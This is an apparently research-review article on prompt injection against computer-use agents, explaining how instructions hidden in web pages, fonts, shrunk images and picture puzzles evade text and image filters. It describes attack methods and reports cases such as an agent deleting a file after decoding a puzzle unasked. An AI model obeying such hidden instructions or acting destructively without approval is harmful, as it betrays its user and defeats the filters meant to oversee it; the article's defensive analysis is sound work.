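# Obfuscated Instructions in Web Pages and the Filters of Computer-Use Agents

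## Computer-use agents, injected instructions and filters

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer by looking at the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. If a user asks it to "put the ingredients of this soup on my shopping list", the agent opens the page, reads it and types the ingredients into the list. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, such as shop owners, reviewers, advertisers and anyone who sends an email. A stranger can write an instruction meant for the agent, and the agent may carry it out as if the user had given it. Developers therefore place filters in front of their agents to search incoming text for such instructions. An instruction can also be written as pictures, symbols or mathematical notation, which a filter that looks for suspicious sentences will miss but the AI model may still understand. Whether the instruction works depends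 first on how the agent takes in the page.

### The agent's loop

A computer-use agent is built around a large language model, usually one that accepts images as well as text. Ordinary software called the harness supplies the model with observations and executes the commands it returns. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) divides this cycle into five steps. First, in perception, the harness captures a screenshot, the state of the page or other data about the environment. Second, it combines this observation with the user's request, the agent's memory and the history of earlier steps. Third, the model reasons in writing about what to do next. Fourth, it outputs an action, such as a click or a string to type, and the harness executes it. Fifth, in feedback, the harness observes the effect. The cycle repeats until the task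 ends. In the soup example, the agent might click "show full recipe" in one round and type "leeks" into the list in the next. Each round adds new page content while earlier observations stay in the model's context, so a line from the first page can still influence the ninth round.

Agents differ most at the perception step. OpenAI's *Computer using agent* describes a system that works from raw pixels and acts through a virtual mouse and keyboard. Other agents receive the page as text. The browser keeps a structured representation of the page's elements, called the Document Object Model (DOM), and automation software can turn it into a text outline. In an example from *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a submit button appears in the outline as a line with its type, label and a reference code, and the model returns that code to press the button. Such an agent needs no vision, though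 some agents receive both page elements and a screenshot.

Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out in *VPI-Bench* that attacks through a page's underlying code fail against an agent that works only from the rendered screen. They also distinguish browser-use agents, which can buy, post or send within a web browser, from computer-use agents with full access, which can also open local files and run commands. Of the 306 test cases in their benchmark, 71.6% need that wider access.

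### Indirect prompt injection

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the attack. It showed that an outsider could manipulate a language model remotely, by placing instructions in material the system would later retrieve. Researchers had previously assumed that the manipulator was the person typing to the model. In one test, the chat assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser read the page its user had open, and instructions on that page affected the assistant even when the user could not see them.

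Damianakis and Psounis (2026) define prompt injection formally in *SoK*. The model's input is a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the operator's standing instructions, u is the user's message and d is outside data, such as web pages, documents and tool results. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as information. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party puts text x into one segment of d, written so that the model treats it as an instruction with high authority. The attacker seeks the x that maximises the probability that the response R achieves the attacker's objective O, against the operator's rules or the user's intent. The same formula describes direct injection when x is in u and the attacker is the user. The formula uses a probability because models generate their output with some randomness, so the same page can succeed on one visit and fail on the next.

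A comparison with SQL injection helps explain why a model would act on anything in d. In SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values so that the database can never interpret a value as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent fix. A model receives one sequence of tokens, the small units into which software cuts its input, and predicts the next one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to grammar. A parser can tell SQL code from SQL data, but natural language has no grammar that separates instructions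 from data, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Developers label the parts of the input with tags that mark text as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal activity reflects those tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained small classifiers to recognise the tag from that activity. They then put a whole conversation about gardening, including the model's own reasoning, inside user tags. The classifiers still gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and only 2% of being user text, so style had outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it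 was highest. This second result is a correlation. The experiments also used sentences, which have a style to imitate, so they don't show what happens when an instruction arrives as a row of pictures.

The preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention of injection attacks is impossible when a model maps instructions and data into the same mathematical space and nothing enforces a separation. This rules out a guarantee from the model alone, but it does not imply how often attacks succeed, and such a model may still resist most of them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition with about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in which success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

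### What the attacker controls

Most studies of these attacks share a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker can and cannot do. Jones and colleagues assume a remote adversary who can write web content, linked files, interface elements and the text that tools return, but who cannot tamper with the agent's platform, the model's internal parameters or the user's request. Zverev and colleagues list three routes of attack: running a whole website, posting text or images on a trusted site as an ordinary user, and controlling a third-party frame, such as an advertisement, on a trusted page. Because of the second and third routes, a site's address is weak evidence of who wrote a given line. A shop page, for example, can show the operator's price next to a stranger's review, and only the operator reliably knows who wrote each. Cao and colleagues note that these attacks don't require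 a break-in, because sellers control their own product pages and anyone can send an email.

Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows, and success rates mean little without that detail. In *VPI-Bench*, the attacker knows neither the user's request nor the agent's design, and leaves instructions where agents are likely to encounter them. Participants in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger. The organisers therefore call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not an estimate of real attacks. Zverev and colleagues assume the strongest attacker, one who dictates the model's output whenever untrusted content has entered its input. This assumption is suitable for testing a defence that claims to hold whichever model drives the agent, but not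 for estimating how often a real model follows injected instructions.

Writers often describe such attacks as working "without user interaction", or as "zero-click". The user gives the agent an ordinary task and does nothing more, and the agent comes across the hostile content while carrying it out. This differs from what Greshake and colleagues call a user-driven injection, in which the attacker tricks a person into pasting the text into a chatbot. The hostile content does not have to be invisible. Most people would notice the pop-ups in *VPI-Bench*, but nobody is watching while the agent works. Reading the agent's report afterwards may not help either, because most attacks in the competition counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no clue. Some agents ask for confirmation before a risky step, but Jones and colleagues treat that safeguard as one an attacker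 can get around.

### Three targets of concealment

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) distinguishes three targets an attacker may hide an instruction from: the human viewer, the filter, and the model's caution, meaning its trained tendency to notice and refuse suspicious requests.

Suppose the soup page carries an instruction to add lemons to the shopping list. Its writer could set the sentence in white letters on a white background. A human visitor sees blank space, but a filter or agent that reads the page's text gets the full sentence. An agent that works from screenshots can't see the sentence either, so the attack fails. The writer could instead use a few small pictures that together suggest lemons and a list. The visitor sees them but may take them for decoration. The text filter has no sentence to examine, but a model with vision may work out the meaning. Or the writer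 could add a friendly tip saying that cooks who save this recipe usually buy lemons as well. The visitor and the filter can both read the tip, but nothing in it looks like a command, so there is little to trigger the model's caution.

McHugh treats concealment as one of seven components in a model. Five belong to the injected text: the carrier, the concealment, the break with the preceding context, the escalation of privilege and the payload. The other two, the route in and the channel that returns results to the attacker, describe the text's surroundings. Carrier and concealment are easy to confuse. When a job applicant hides white text in a CV, the CV is the carrier, an otherwise harmless document that gets the text into the system, and the white lettering is the concealment.

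Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts injections by how the attacker builds the instruction, rather than by how the text arrives or what the attacker wants done. It has six classes, and one attack can belong to several. They used a language model to label 4,663 attack templates, mostly from published benchmarks, and a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant and could adapt to its defences. The first author separately labelled 300 records, and the model's class labels closely matched those.

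| PIAtlas class | What the attacker alters | Benchmark templates | Competition templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | Legibility to inspection | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 14% | 4% |
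| Output coercion | The form of the response | 8% | 12% |

The gap in the third row is large, but some of it should be discounted. Obfuscation here includes misspelling, translation and rewording, so 69% is not the share of attacks written in symbols. One large benchmark with practically no obfuscation supplies 2,000 of the benchmark templates, although without it the benchmark figure would still be only about 9%. The competition column also counts attempts whether or not they succeeded, and only about 2% of distinct submissions to that contest and a second one achieved their aim. The two researchers also examined thirteen publicly disclosed incidents and found obfuscation in one, or two if documented variants count. People who face a live filter evidently use obfuscation far more than benchmark authors do, but there is little public evidence so far that it has mattered in real incidents.

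Definitions also affect such counts. McHugh counts white text on a white background as concealment, whereas PIAtlas classifies it as delivery because the words reach the model unchanged. PIAtlas also treats an image of a sentence as delivery and classifies the sentence by its words. A photograph of a plain English command is therefore not obfuscated under this rule, even though a text filter would miss it.

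### Where a filter can sit

A check can run at four points in the loop, two before the model has interpreted the page and two after. Whether it runs before or after matters a great deal when the instruction is encoded.

The first check is a text filter, which compares the page's extracted text with fixed patterns or runs it through a trained classifier. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites earlier demonstrations in which instructions embedded in images evaded text-only filters. A second check can therefore examine the screenshot, using character recognition or a model with vision. Jones and colleagues argue that computer-use agents need this second check because an instruction can reach them through pixels alone.

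A filter can check the model's output, which includes the reply and, where the developer has access to it, the written reasoning. An instruction that was a puzzle on the page may appear there in plain words. But the reasoning is long, and according to Dziemian and colleagues, leading providers typically hide the raw version from users. Many output filters also look for harmful text, which an instruction such as "add lemons" does not contain.

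The last position is between the model's decision and its execution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a monitor, either a set of rules or a second model, that compares the planned action with the user's original request. A separate model in this role is called a guard model, and developers can put one at any of the four positions. When the action is checked, the form in which the instruction arrived no longer matters. David C would put more effort into fixed limits on what a system may do than into keeping bad content out. But actions can be hard to judge. A click may follow a link or delete an account, as Zverev and colleagues observe, and the harness cannot always determine which beforehand. A harmful action may also fit the task. The competition's designers chose target actions close to the agent's existing task, such as marking an important email as read while sorting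 the inbox. Adding lemons to a shopping list would pass the monitor's check for the same reason.

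## Why the filter and the agent can read different pages

A filter in front of the model protects the agent only if it inspects what the model will receive. This is difficult because software converts a web page several times before it reaches the model. The server sends source code. A program may extract plain text from it, or a browser may build an outline for screen readers and draw an image, which is often scaled down before it reaches the model. Most of these conversions lose content, and some add it. If the filter inspects one version and the model receives another, an instruction may exist only in the model's version.

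### From source code to screenshot

The soup page starts as HTML, the source code that the server sends. The HTML contains the recipe, the styling rules and a lot that browsers never display, such as programmers' comments and metadata for search engines. It contains the addresses of the pictures but not the pictures themselves, so it doesn't include words added to a photograph of the soup. Raw HTML is also long. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) shows a single form field that takes more than 100 lines.

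A text extractor shortens the page by discarding the tags and keeping the text between them. Extractors usually ignore the styling rules, so invisible sentences come out looking the same as visible ones. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test of this on 15 September 2026. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections containing six instructions for AI assistants, five hidden and one in a visible note. One asked the assistant to create a task, and another to tell the user that the £52 subscription was free. The extractor dropped two of the six, one in an HTML comment and one in an image's alternative text (the description a page's author attaches to the image). The other four reached the model as ordinary page text. Saxton asked about the bins by three routes, one of them an agent that could run commands and send email. All three gave the right answer,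 listed the four instructions as untrusted and carried out none of them. The test covered only one page and one home-built system, so it is better evidence about what text reaches a model than about how models respond.

Browsers also build an accessibility tree, an outline for screen readers that lists headings, links, buttons and text by role. The 100-line form field takes up only a few lines in this tree. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows one wiki page as HTML, as a tree and as a screenshot, and the tree's entries carry labels such as "clickable" and "visible". The tree normally leaves out elements that the styling removes from display or that the page's author marked as hidden from screen readers. It keeps white text because it doesn't record colour. For a picture, it includes only the alternative text. One picture on a forum page in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) has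 no alternative text, and its entry reads "image" followed by empty quotation marks.

When the browser draws a page (rendering), it adds the photographs, colours and letter shapes. It leaves out comments, covered text and, until the agent scrolls, anything below the edge of the window. A screenshot can also lack things that a person at the same screen would see. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a screenshot-based agent whose browser drew some dropdown lists outside the page, so those lists never appeared in the screenshot, even when open. In one task, the model clicked the same dropdown nine times and gave up.

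The last conversion can happen without the developer noticing. Han's agent kept missing its targets, and none of its 1,312 clicks on a 1920×1080 screen landed to the right of pixel 1440 or below pixel 810. A test image with six markers showed that the model's interface was shrinking each screenshot to about 1440×810, so the model gave positions in the smaller image. Anthropic's documentation gives a similar size, 1456×819, for the same screenshot. Anthropic's software then pads the bottom of the image to make its height 840 pixels, a multiple of 28. The shrinking reduces a letter 12 pixels tall to about 9 pixels.

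The table covers Saxton's six instructions, plus a seventh drawn into an image, across four versions of a page. Saxton measured the extracted-text entries for the first six rows. The other entries follow from how browsers usually build each version.

| Where the instruction sits | HTML source | Extracted text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | yes | no | no | no |
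| Block styled not to display | yes | yes | no | no |
| White text on white | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Alternative text of an image | yes | no | yes | no |
| One-pixel element marked as hidden from screen readers | yes | yes | no | no |
| Visible note | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Words painted into a picture | no | no | no | yes |

### Text that no visitor sees

Real pages already carry hidden instructions like Saxton's. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-facing servers for 3,963 typical phrases. They confirmed 15,387 injected instructions, about 70% of them in places browsers never display. Of the total, 7,887 were in response headers, the technical fields a server sends ahead of the page. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. Of these, 2,703 were hidden by styling, only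 236 were visible, and most of the rest had disappeared by the time the researchers loaded the pages.

Low contrast between text and background was the most common styling method, with 2,397 cases, and it often occurred together with tiny text or an element placed on top. That count is probably too high because it includes text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, and text just under that threshold is pale but readable. The search also relied on known phrases, so it could not find instructions written in pictures or symbols.

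The version of the page also affected how often models followed injected instructions. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them, using four versions of each page. Models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the rendered page and 0.2% on the complete server response. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to lost context, since plain text lacks the markup that can reveal that a sentence is hidden. Some of the difference also comes from failed runs. HTML and complete responses were too long for some of the models, and 20.3% and 25.8% of those runs, respectively, ended in errors. Only 3.5% of snapshot runs did, which makes snapshots the fairer comparison with plain text, although some of the hidden instructions may have been missing from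 them.

A filter that inspects extracted text receives these hidden sentences, which helps if the agent works from the same text. If the agent works from screenshots, the filter flags sentences that the model never receives. In both cases, the filter can't tell that the sentences were hidden. *The Cognitive Firewall* addresses this by getting the final style of each piece of text from the browser and comparing it with the page's structure. Its prototype checks opacity and font size but not colour contrast, so it would miss white text on a white background, an example of the hiding method that Khodayari and colleagues found most often.

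Fonts can also separate what people see from what software reads. A font file links each character code in a text to a drawn shape, and the shape need not match the letter. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, made fonts that showed people harmless words while the underlying codes spelled an instruction. They then asked language models to read web pages and PDF files that used these fonts. The planted text redirected a company slogan in 46.67% of attempts with web pages and 70% with PDFs. For political messages, the rates were 20% and 63.33%. All four figures are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests small samples, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) used the same method on scientific papers sent to AI reviewers, with the instruction displayed as something like a copyright notice. The font misleads only the human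 reader, since a text filter receives the instruction in plain characters and can catch it.

### Words that exist only on the screen

The opposite mismatch is worse for a text filter because the instruction never enters the text it inspects. If someone edits the photograph of the soup to include the words "add lemons to the list", a screenshot-based agent can read them, but the filter receives only the address of the image file.

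*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, describes a test of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser and a competitor to Brave's own. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask a question about it. The Brave team put instructions into an image in faint light blue on yellow, which people would hardly notice, and Comet treated them as commands. Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet used character recognition to turn the image into text, but they could not confirm this because its code is not public. They reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October. The post shows that hidden instructions can reach the model through a screenshot, but it gives no success rate, and the attack works only if the user chooses to take one. Brave had earlier reported a similar weakness in *Agentic Browser Security*, which found that Comet passed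 page text to its model without separating it from the user's request. A text filter would have covered only the attack through page text.

Faint text works only if a person overlooks it and the software can still read it. White text on a white background fails the second condition because the pixels are identical. *SnapGuard* (2026), a proposed detector for screenshot-based agents, reverses an image's contrast before extracting its text, because weak contrast hinders extraction. Shrinking faint text makes it even harder for the software to read, since thin strokes blend into the background and small letters lose the details that distinguish them. Models also misread ornate or distorted lettering. An agent that misreads "lemons" as "melons" has still followed the attacker's instruction, but an attack that needs an exact web address would fail if the agent misread one letter.

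Font remapping works in this direction too. LayerX, a browser security company, built a page whose source text was mostly video game fan fiction, plus a stretch of apparently random characters. The page's styling hid the fan fiction, and a custom font displayed the characters as readable directions for the visitor. Following them would have given an outsider control of the visitor's computer. In December 2025 LayerX asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether the page was safe, and it reported that none detected the danger.

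LayerX's test does not fully support its claim that the attack compromises every AI system on the market. All 11 assistants it tested worked from HTML without rendering the page. The attack also needed a person to follow the directions, which is why several providers rejected the report. Google first gave it a high priority and then closed it in January 2026, while Microsoft, according to LayerX, fixed the problem. LayerX did not test the most relevant arrangement here, a screenshot-based agent behind a text filter. Such an agent would receive the same readable words as the visitor, while its filter would receive the random characters.

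### Instructions that appear when an image shrinks

A filter can inspect a screenshot and still miss an instruction if software shrinks the image afterwards. The software computes each new pixel from several old ones, giving some more weight than others, so an attacker can prepare an image whose words become readable only at the smaller size. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated this on several products, most of them Google's. In Google's command-line assistant, one uploaded image led the model to email the user's calendar data to an outsider. The attack required a setup that approved all tool calls without asking. In another product, the interface displayed the full-size image while the model received the reduced one, so even an attentive user would have checked the wrong image.

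Trail of Bits published demonstrations but no success rates. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) report measurements in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They used an image generator to hide short phrases in textured scenes, such as a pine forest or a pile of clothes. They then trained the generator further on images whose phrase a stand-in model could read at 64×64 pixels but not at 512×512. The researchers chose a final set of 300 test images, from 30 phrases and 10 scenes, before showing any to the four models under test.

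Each model described every image at both sizes and reported any text it could find. Another model, which did not get the image, judged whether the description contained the hidden phrase. The attack success rate is the share of the 300 images for which the description of the small version contained the phrase but the description of the full-size version did not. In this part of the study, an attack counts as a success whether or not the model obeyed the phrase.

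On this measure the average was 58.75%, ranging from 54.33% for Gemini 3 Flash to 62.67% for Qwen3.5-Plus, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in between. The best existing image generator in the comparison reached 41.08%. Short commands in ordinary words generally survived better than strings that depended on formatting symbols. The average for the same images fell at larger sizes, to 17.68% at 128×128 pixels, 6.85% at 224×224 and 5.60% at 336×336. Few screenshots are shrunk as much as from 512 to 64 pixels, and Zhao and colleagues call that setting a stress test.

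They also placed the images on a web page with harmless controls and ten elements belonging to the attacker, and ran two agents on it. Here they scored perceiving and acting separately. An agent perceived the instruction if it stated the hidden words, and acted on it if it used one of the attacker's elements or typed the attacker's text.

| Agent | Measure | Baseline | Study's images |
|---|---|---|---|
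| Gemini 3 Flash | Perceived | 37.33% | 67.67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Acted | 2.33% | 4.00% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Did both | 2.33% | 4.00% |
| GPT-4o | Perceived | 12.67% | 30.33% |
| GPT-4o | Acted | 1.67% | 3.67% |
| GPT-4o | Did both | 1.00% | 3.67% |

The agents perceived the hidden text about twice as often but rarely acted on it. Out of 300 images, Gemini acted on 12 (4.00%), compared with 7 at baseline, and GPT-4o acted on 11, compared with 5. Differences that small could be chance. The perception scores are probably too high for ordinary use, because the task told the agents to inspect the image for hidden text. It is also unclear whether scaling caused those scores. The page displayed each image at 512 pixels, and a typical reduction of the whole screenshot by a quarter would leave it at about 390, a size at which the earlier test suggests little effect. The agents may have found the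 hidden words at nearly full size because they were told to look for them.

### What the filter has to inspect

A filter that runs before the model has to inspect the exact page content that the model receives. Khodayari and colleagues note that a site can serve an injected instruction to particular AI agents and a clean page to everyone else. A filter that downloads its own copy of the page may therefore approve one that the agent never receives.

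With screenshots, the developer has to control the final image. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* advises developers to shrink screenshots before sending them, and Han adopted the same practice, both to make the model's clicks land in the right place. Shrinking them first also improves security because the filter can then inspect the exact image that the model receives. For its dedicated computer-use and browser-use tools, Anthropic's interface rejects oversized screenshots instead of shrinking them, so the developer has to do it. Trail of Bits recommends not shrinking images at all where possible, and otherwise showing the user the image that the model receives.

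Checking screenshots takes more computation than searching text. Khodayari and colleagues could search 1.2 billion addresses because phrase matching takes little computation, and they ruled out trained classifiers as too demanding at that scale. A filter for images has to run character recognition or a vision model on every new screenshot, then interpret any symbols it finds. Han's agent took up to 40 steps per task, with a new screenshot at each. If an agent also receives page text, both the text and the screenshots need checking.

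If the developer can't tell how the image will shrink, the filter has to try several sizes. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, ScaleGuard, which compares the full-size image with nine reduced versions and rejects it if text appears consistently only in the small ones. On 70 attack images, ScaleGuard lowered the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and it rejected none of 70 clean images. When the researchers adapted the attack to the detector, ScaleGuard still lowered the rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 new images. Generic treatments such as blurring and compression made practically no difference. The absolute rates depend heavily on the scoring, and under a stricter judge the 61.4% and 24.3% fell to 15.7% and 5.7%. ScaleGuard also needs ten readings per image, or 400 over a 40-step task, and Zhao and colleagues report no running times.

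LayerX proposes a different check, which compares the text in a page's source with the text visible on the rendered page. This would expose remapped fonts and much hidden text, but the two also differ on legitimate pages, since logos and advertisements often contain words that the source lacks. Han found ordinary sites that use custom fonts to display rarely used characters in the source as digits. On one of them, such characters made up only 3.5% of a line, but they represented the number the agent was looking for, so a filter that discarded every mismatch would have removed it.

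## How a model recovers instructions from symbols, mathematics and pictures

A filter can miss an instruction even when it receives the same input as the model, because some instructions have to be inferred. A row of pictures may convey an instruction without any words, and a formula may convey one using only harmless words.

### Meaning that appears only after interpretation

In July 2025, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a simple example in *Securing Agentic AI*. It is a row of pictures of a printer, a person waving and a globe. The row is a rebus, a puzzle in which pictures stand for words, and the solution is "print hello world". Programmers use "print" for the command that displays text, and "Hello, world" is the traditional output of a beginner's first program. The model solved the rebus and wrote that program.

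Character recognition finds no letters in the row of pictures. A filter that turns pictures into descriptions produces "a printer, a person waving and a globe", which is accurate and harmless. Even with better image recognition, the filter would still have to interpret the printer as "print", the wave as "hello" and the globe as "world", and then recognise the phrase from programming.

Symbolic encoding means expressing an instruction in pictograms, emoji, mathematical notation or another sign system instead of ordinary sentences. Mathematical notation hides less than pictures do. Suppose the soup page contained the line select(agent, blue link). A text filter would receive all of it in plain letters. But in formal logic, an expression like this is a statement that names a relation and the things it relates. It contains no imperative sentence, isn't addressed to anyone, and could plausibly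 appear in software documentation. It works as an instruction only if the model makes three assumptions that the notation doesn't state: that "agent" means the model itself, that "select" means "click", and that it should now make the statement true. A filter could search for the word "select", but it would also flag pages about databases and web forms.

Instructions encoded in symbols, mathematics or pictures lose some precision. Three pictures can suggest "Hello, world" because the model already knows the phrase, but they can't easily spell out an exact email address. The model has to infer any missing details from context, and it may guess wrong. A formula can contain the address, but then the filter can find it too.

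### How well models solve picture puzzles

*Hidden Meanings in Plain Sight* (Kasaei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2026) breaks rebus solving into steps, using a puzzle that shows a red letter E and the word GO twice. The model has to notice the colour and the repetition, connect them with sounds and idioms ("red E", "two GOs"), and combine the results into "ready to go". It also has to avoid the more obvious answer, a literal description of the image.

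Models vary widely in how well they decode pictures and symbols. *Puzzled by Puzzles* (Lee, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 432 English rebuses, with GPT-4o judging the answers. OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 solved about 55%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 47%, GPT-4o 27% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 16%. Expert human solvers reached 81%, and non-experts ranged from 22% to 45%. Direct substitutions, where a picture or symbol stands for a word, were easier than wordplay. When answers had to match exactly, o3 solved 63% of the 35 puzzles that involved substitution and 50% of the 78 that involved sounds or puns. The "print hello world" rebus relies mostly on substitution.

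Kasaei and colleagues tested nine smaller open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 1,164 rebuses. The best model gave the exact answer 8.1% of the time. On a more lenient scale, where GPT-4o rated from 0 to 1 how close each answer was in meaning to the correct one, no model averaged more than 0.17.

These figures are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve today. OpenAI has since deprecated o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, *thinking with images*, 2025), and Kasaei and colleagues tested no closed models. The puzzles are also meant to be difficult, whereas an attacker can choose an easy one and try it on the target model first. On the other hand, the figures may overstate the models' ability, because both research teams took puzzles from the same public website and some models may have seen the answers in training. The results do show that one model may read a row of pictures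 as an instruction when another does not.

### NVIDIA's two demonstrations

The July 2025 post contains five videos. In one, a model reads a line of code printed on a T-shirt and writes the corresponding program. The other four use only pictures, which the model interprets as a hello-world program, a sleep timer, a command to read a file and a command to delete one. For the hello-world program and the sleep timer, the model only writes code in its reply, which any chat model can do. According to the caption of the last video, the model executed the deletion, but NVIDIA doesn't describe the tool it used or say whether anyone had to approve the step. The captions and surrounding text don't identify the model in any of the videos. The post lists OpenAI's o-series, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 4 as models with built-in visual reasoning, but not as the models tested.

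The second post, NVIDIA's *How Hackers Exploit AI’s Problem-Solving Instincts*, followed a week later and gives more detail. NVIDIA sent Gemini 2.5 Pro an image of a sliding puzzle, a four-by-four grid of scrambled letter tiles. The model could run terminal commands in a workspace that held a file called secrets.txt. After eight seconds of reasoning, it concluded that the tiles spelled "delete the file". The puzzle didn't name a file, and the model chose secrets.txt because it was there. It announced the deletion and, according to NVIDIA, carried it out. Another video shows a model solving a scrambled puzzle and running a network command.

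The model was acting as an agent, but it was not browsing. Its reply refers to "the image you sent", and its reasoning mentions the user's "implicit instructions", so the puzzle arrived in the user's message and not as outside data. People often send models puzzles they want solved, so it was reasonable for the model to attribute this one to its user. Deleting a file without asking was still a serious mistake, but the test doesn't show that the model would give the same authority to a puzzle it found on a stranger's page.

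According to NVIDIA's post, an attacker could put a puzzle on a web page, and an agent would solve it and carry out the command. The post applies the same reasoning to robots that unlock doors and vehicles that leave their route, but reports no test of any of these scenarios. It claims that the weaknesses are exploitable today in production systems, although it also describes its findings as proof of concept from controlled testing.

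Neither post gives a success rate or a number of attempts, or compares the puzzle with the same command in plain words. If Gemini would also have deleted the file when its user wrote "delete the file", the puzzle's only effect would have been to get the command past a text filter. That would still matter to someone relying on the filter, but it wouldn't confirm NVIDIA's suggestion that puzzles make a model more obedient by hijacking its "pattern completion algorithms". The evidence for such a mechanism is one transcript of the model's stated reasoning, with no measurement of its internal activity.

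Most of the proposed defences apply after the model has interpreted the input. In July, NVIDIA recommended checking a model's output before it triggers code, file access or system changes, and requiring explicit confirmation for sensitive actions. It also recommended runtime monitoring, rate limits, a way to reverse changes, analysis of meaning across text and images, and continued attack testing. In August, NVIDIA listed four research directions: validating actions regardless of the reasoning behind them, detecting puzzles before the model starts on them, separating problem-solving from access to tools, and checking the reasoning itself. It tested none of the four, and said they first need work across several model architectures.

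### Whether early fusion is the cause

NVIDIA attributes the attacks to early fusion, a design in which a model processes text and images in a shared representation. In an older design, separate software turns an image into words, by character recognition or captioning, and the language model receives only the words.

The July post explains early fusion using Llama 4 as its example. Software splits the user's text into tokens and resizes the image. A vision encoder, a network trained on images, helps turn the image into a series of small patches, each represented by a list of numbers. A further step converts each list to the format the language model uses for text tokens. The software then places the patches among the tokens in a single sequence, so the model can relate any patch to any word from its first layers. NVIDIA says that a patch showing a "STOP" sign ends up close to the written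 word "STOP" in this shared space. By extension, a picture of a printer would end up near "print".

Meta also describes Llama 4 as an early-fusion model and says that this design let it train on text, images and video jointly. But the fusion isn't complete, because Meta trained the vision encoder separately, with a Llama model whose parameters it kept fixed (*The Llama 4 Herd*, 2026).

NVIDIA's demonstrations don't establish that this design is the cause, because they include no model with a different design for comparison. The July post also describes o3 and o4-mini as having a fused architecture, citing OpenAI's announcement of the two models. The new capability OpenAI announced there was cropping, enlarging and rotating images during reasoning, which is separate from how the models first combine text and pixels.

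Lee and colleagues tested the idea more directly by replacing each rebus with a detailed caption and asking four models to solve it from the words alone.

| Model | Solved from the picture | Solved from a caption |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 55.6% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.0% | 4.7% |

o4-mini kept most of its ability when it had a caption instead of the image. A detailed caption may give away part of the answer by mentioning just the features that matter, so the 48% score may be too high. Even so, a model can evidently recover much of a rebus's meaning through language. Reasoning ability also seems to matter more than the ability to take in images. GPT-4o and o3 both accept images directly, but o3 solved twice as many puzzles. Lee and colleagues attribute the models' failures mainly to weak reasoning rather than weak perception.

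Another of their tests gives NVIDIA's explanation some support. They used encoders that place pictures and phrases in a shared space to check which phrase was nearest to each rebus. The best encoder ranked the right answer first for 32.2% of the puzzles, without a language model to reason about them. A shared space can therefore hold some of the meaning of a rebus. But 340 of the 432 puzzles contain text, and an encoder may have matched words in the picture with words in the answer.

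Early fusion may make such attacks easier, but they don't require it. Going back to the older design would not make a text filter effective. The caption for the hello-world rebus would read "a printer, a person waving and a globe", and the filter would pass it to a language model that might solve the puzzle from those words.

### Notations that safety training rarely covers

Developers first train a model on vast amounts of material, including mathematics, code and emoji. They then use a much smaller set of examples to teach it which requests to refuse. If nearly all of those examples are ordinary sentences, the model may understand a request in another notation but fail to refuse it, because it has hardly ever practised refusing requests in that form. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, credit Wei and colleagues with describing this problem in 2023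 as mismatched generalisation.

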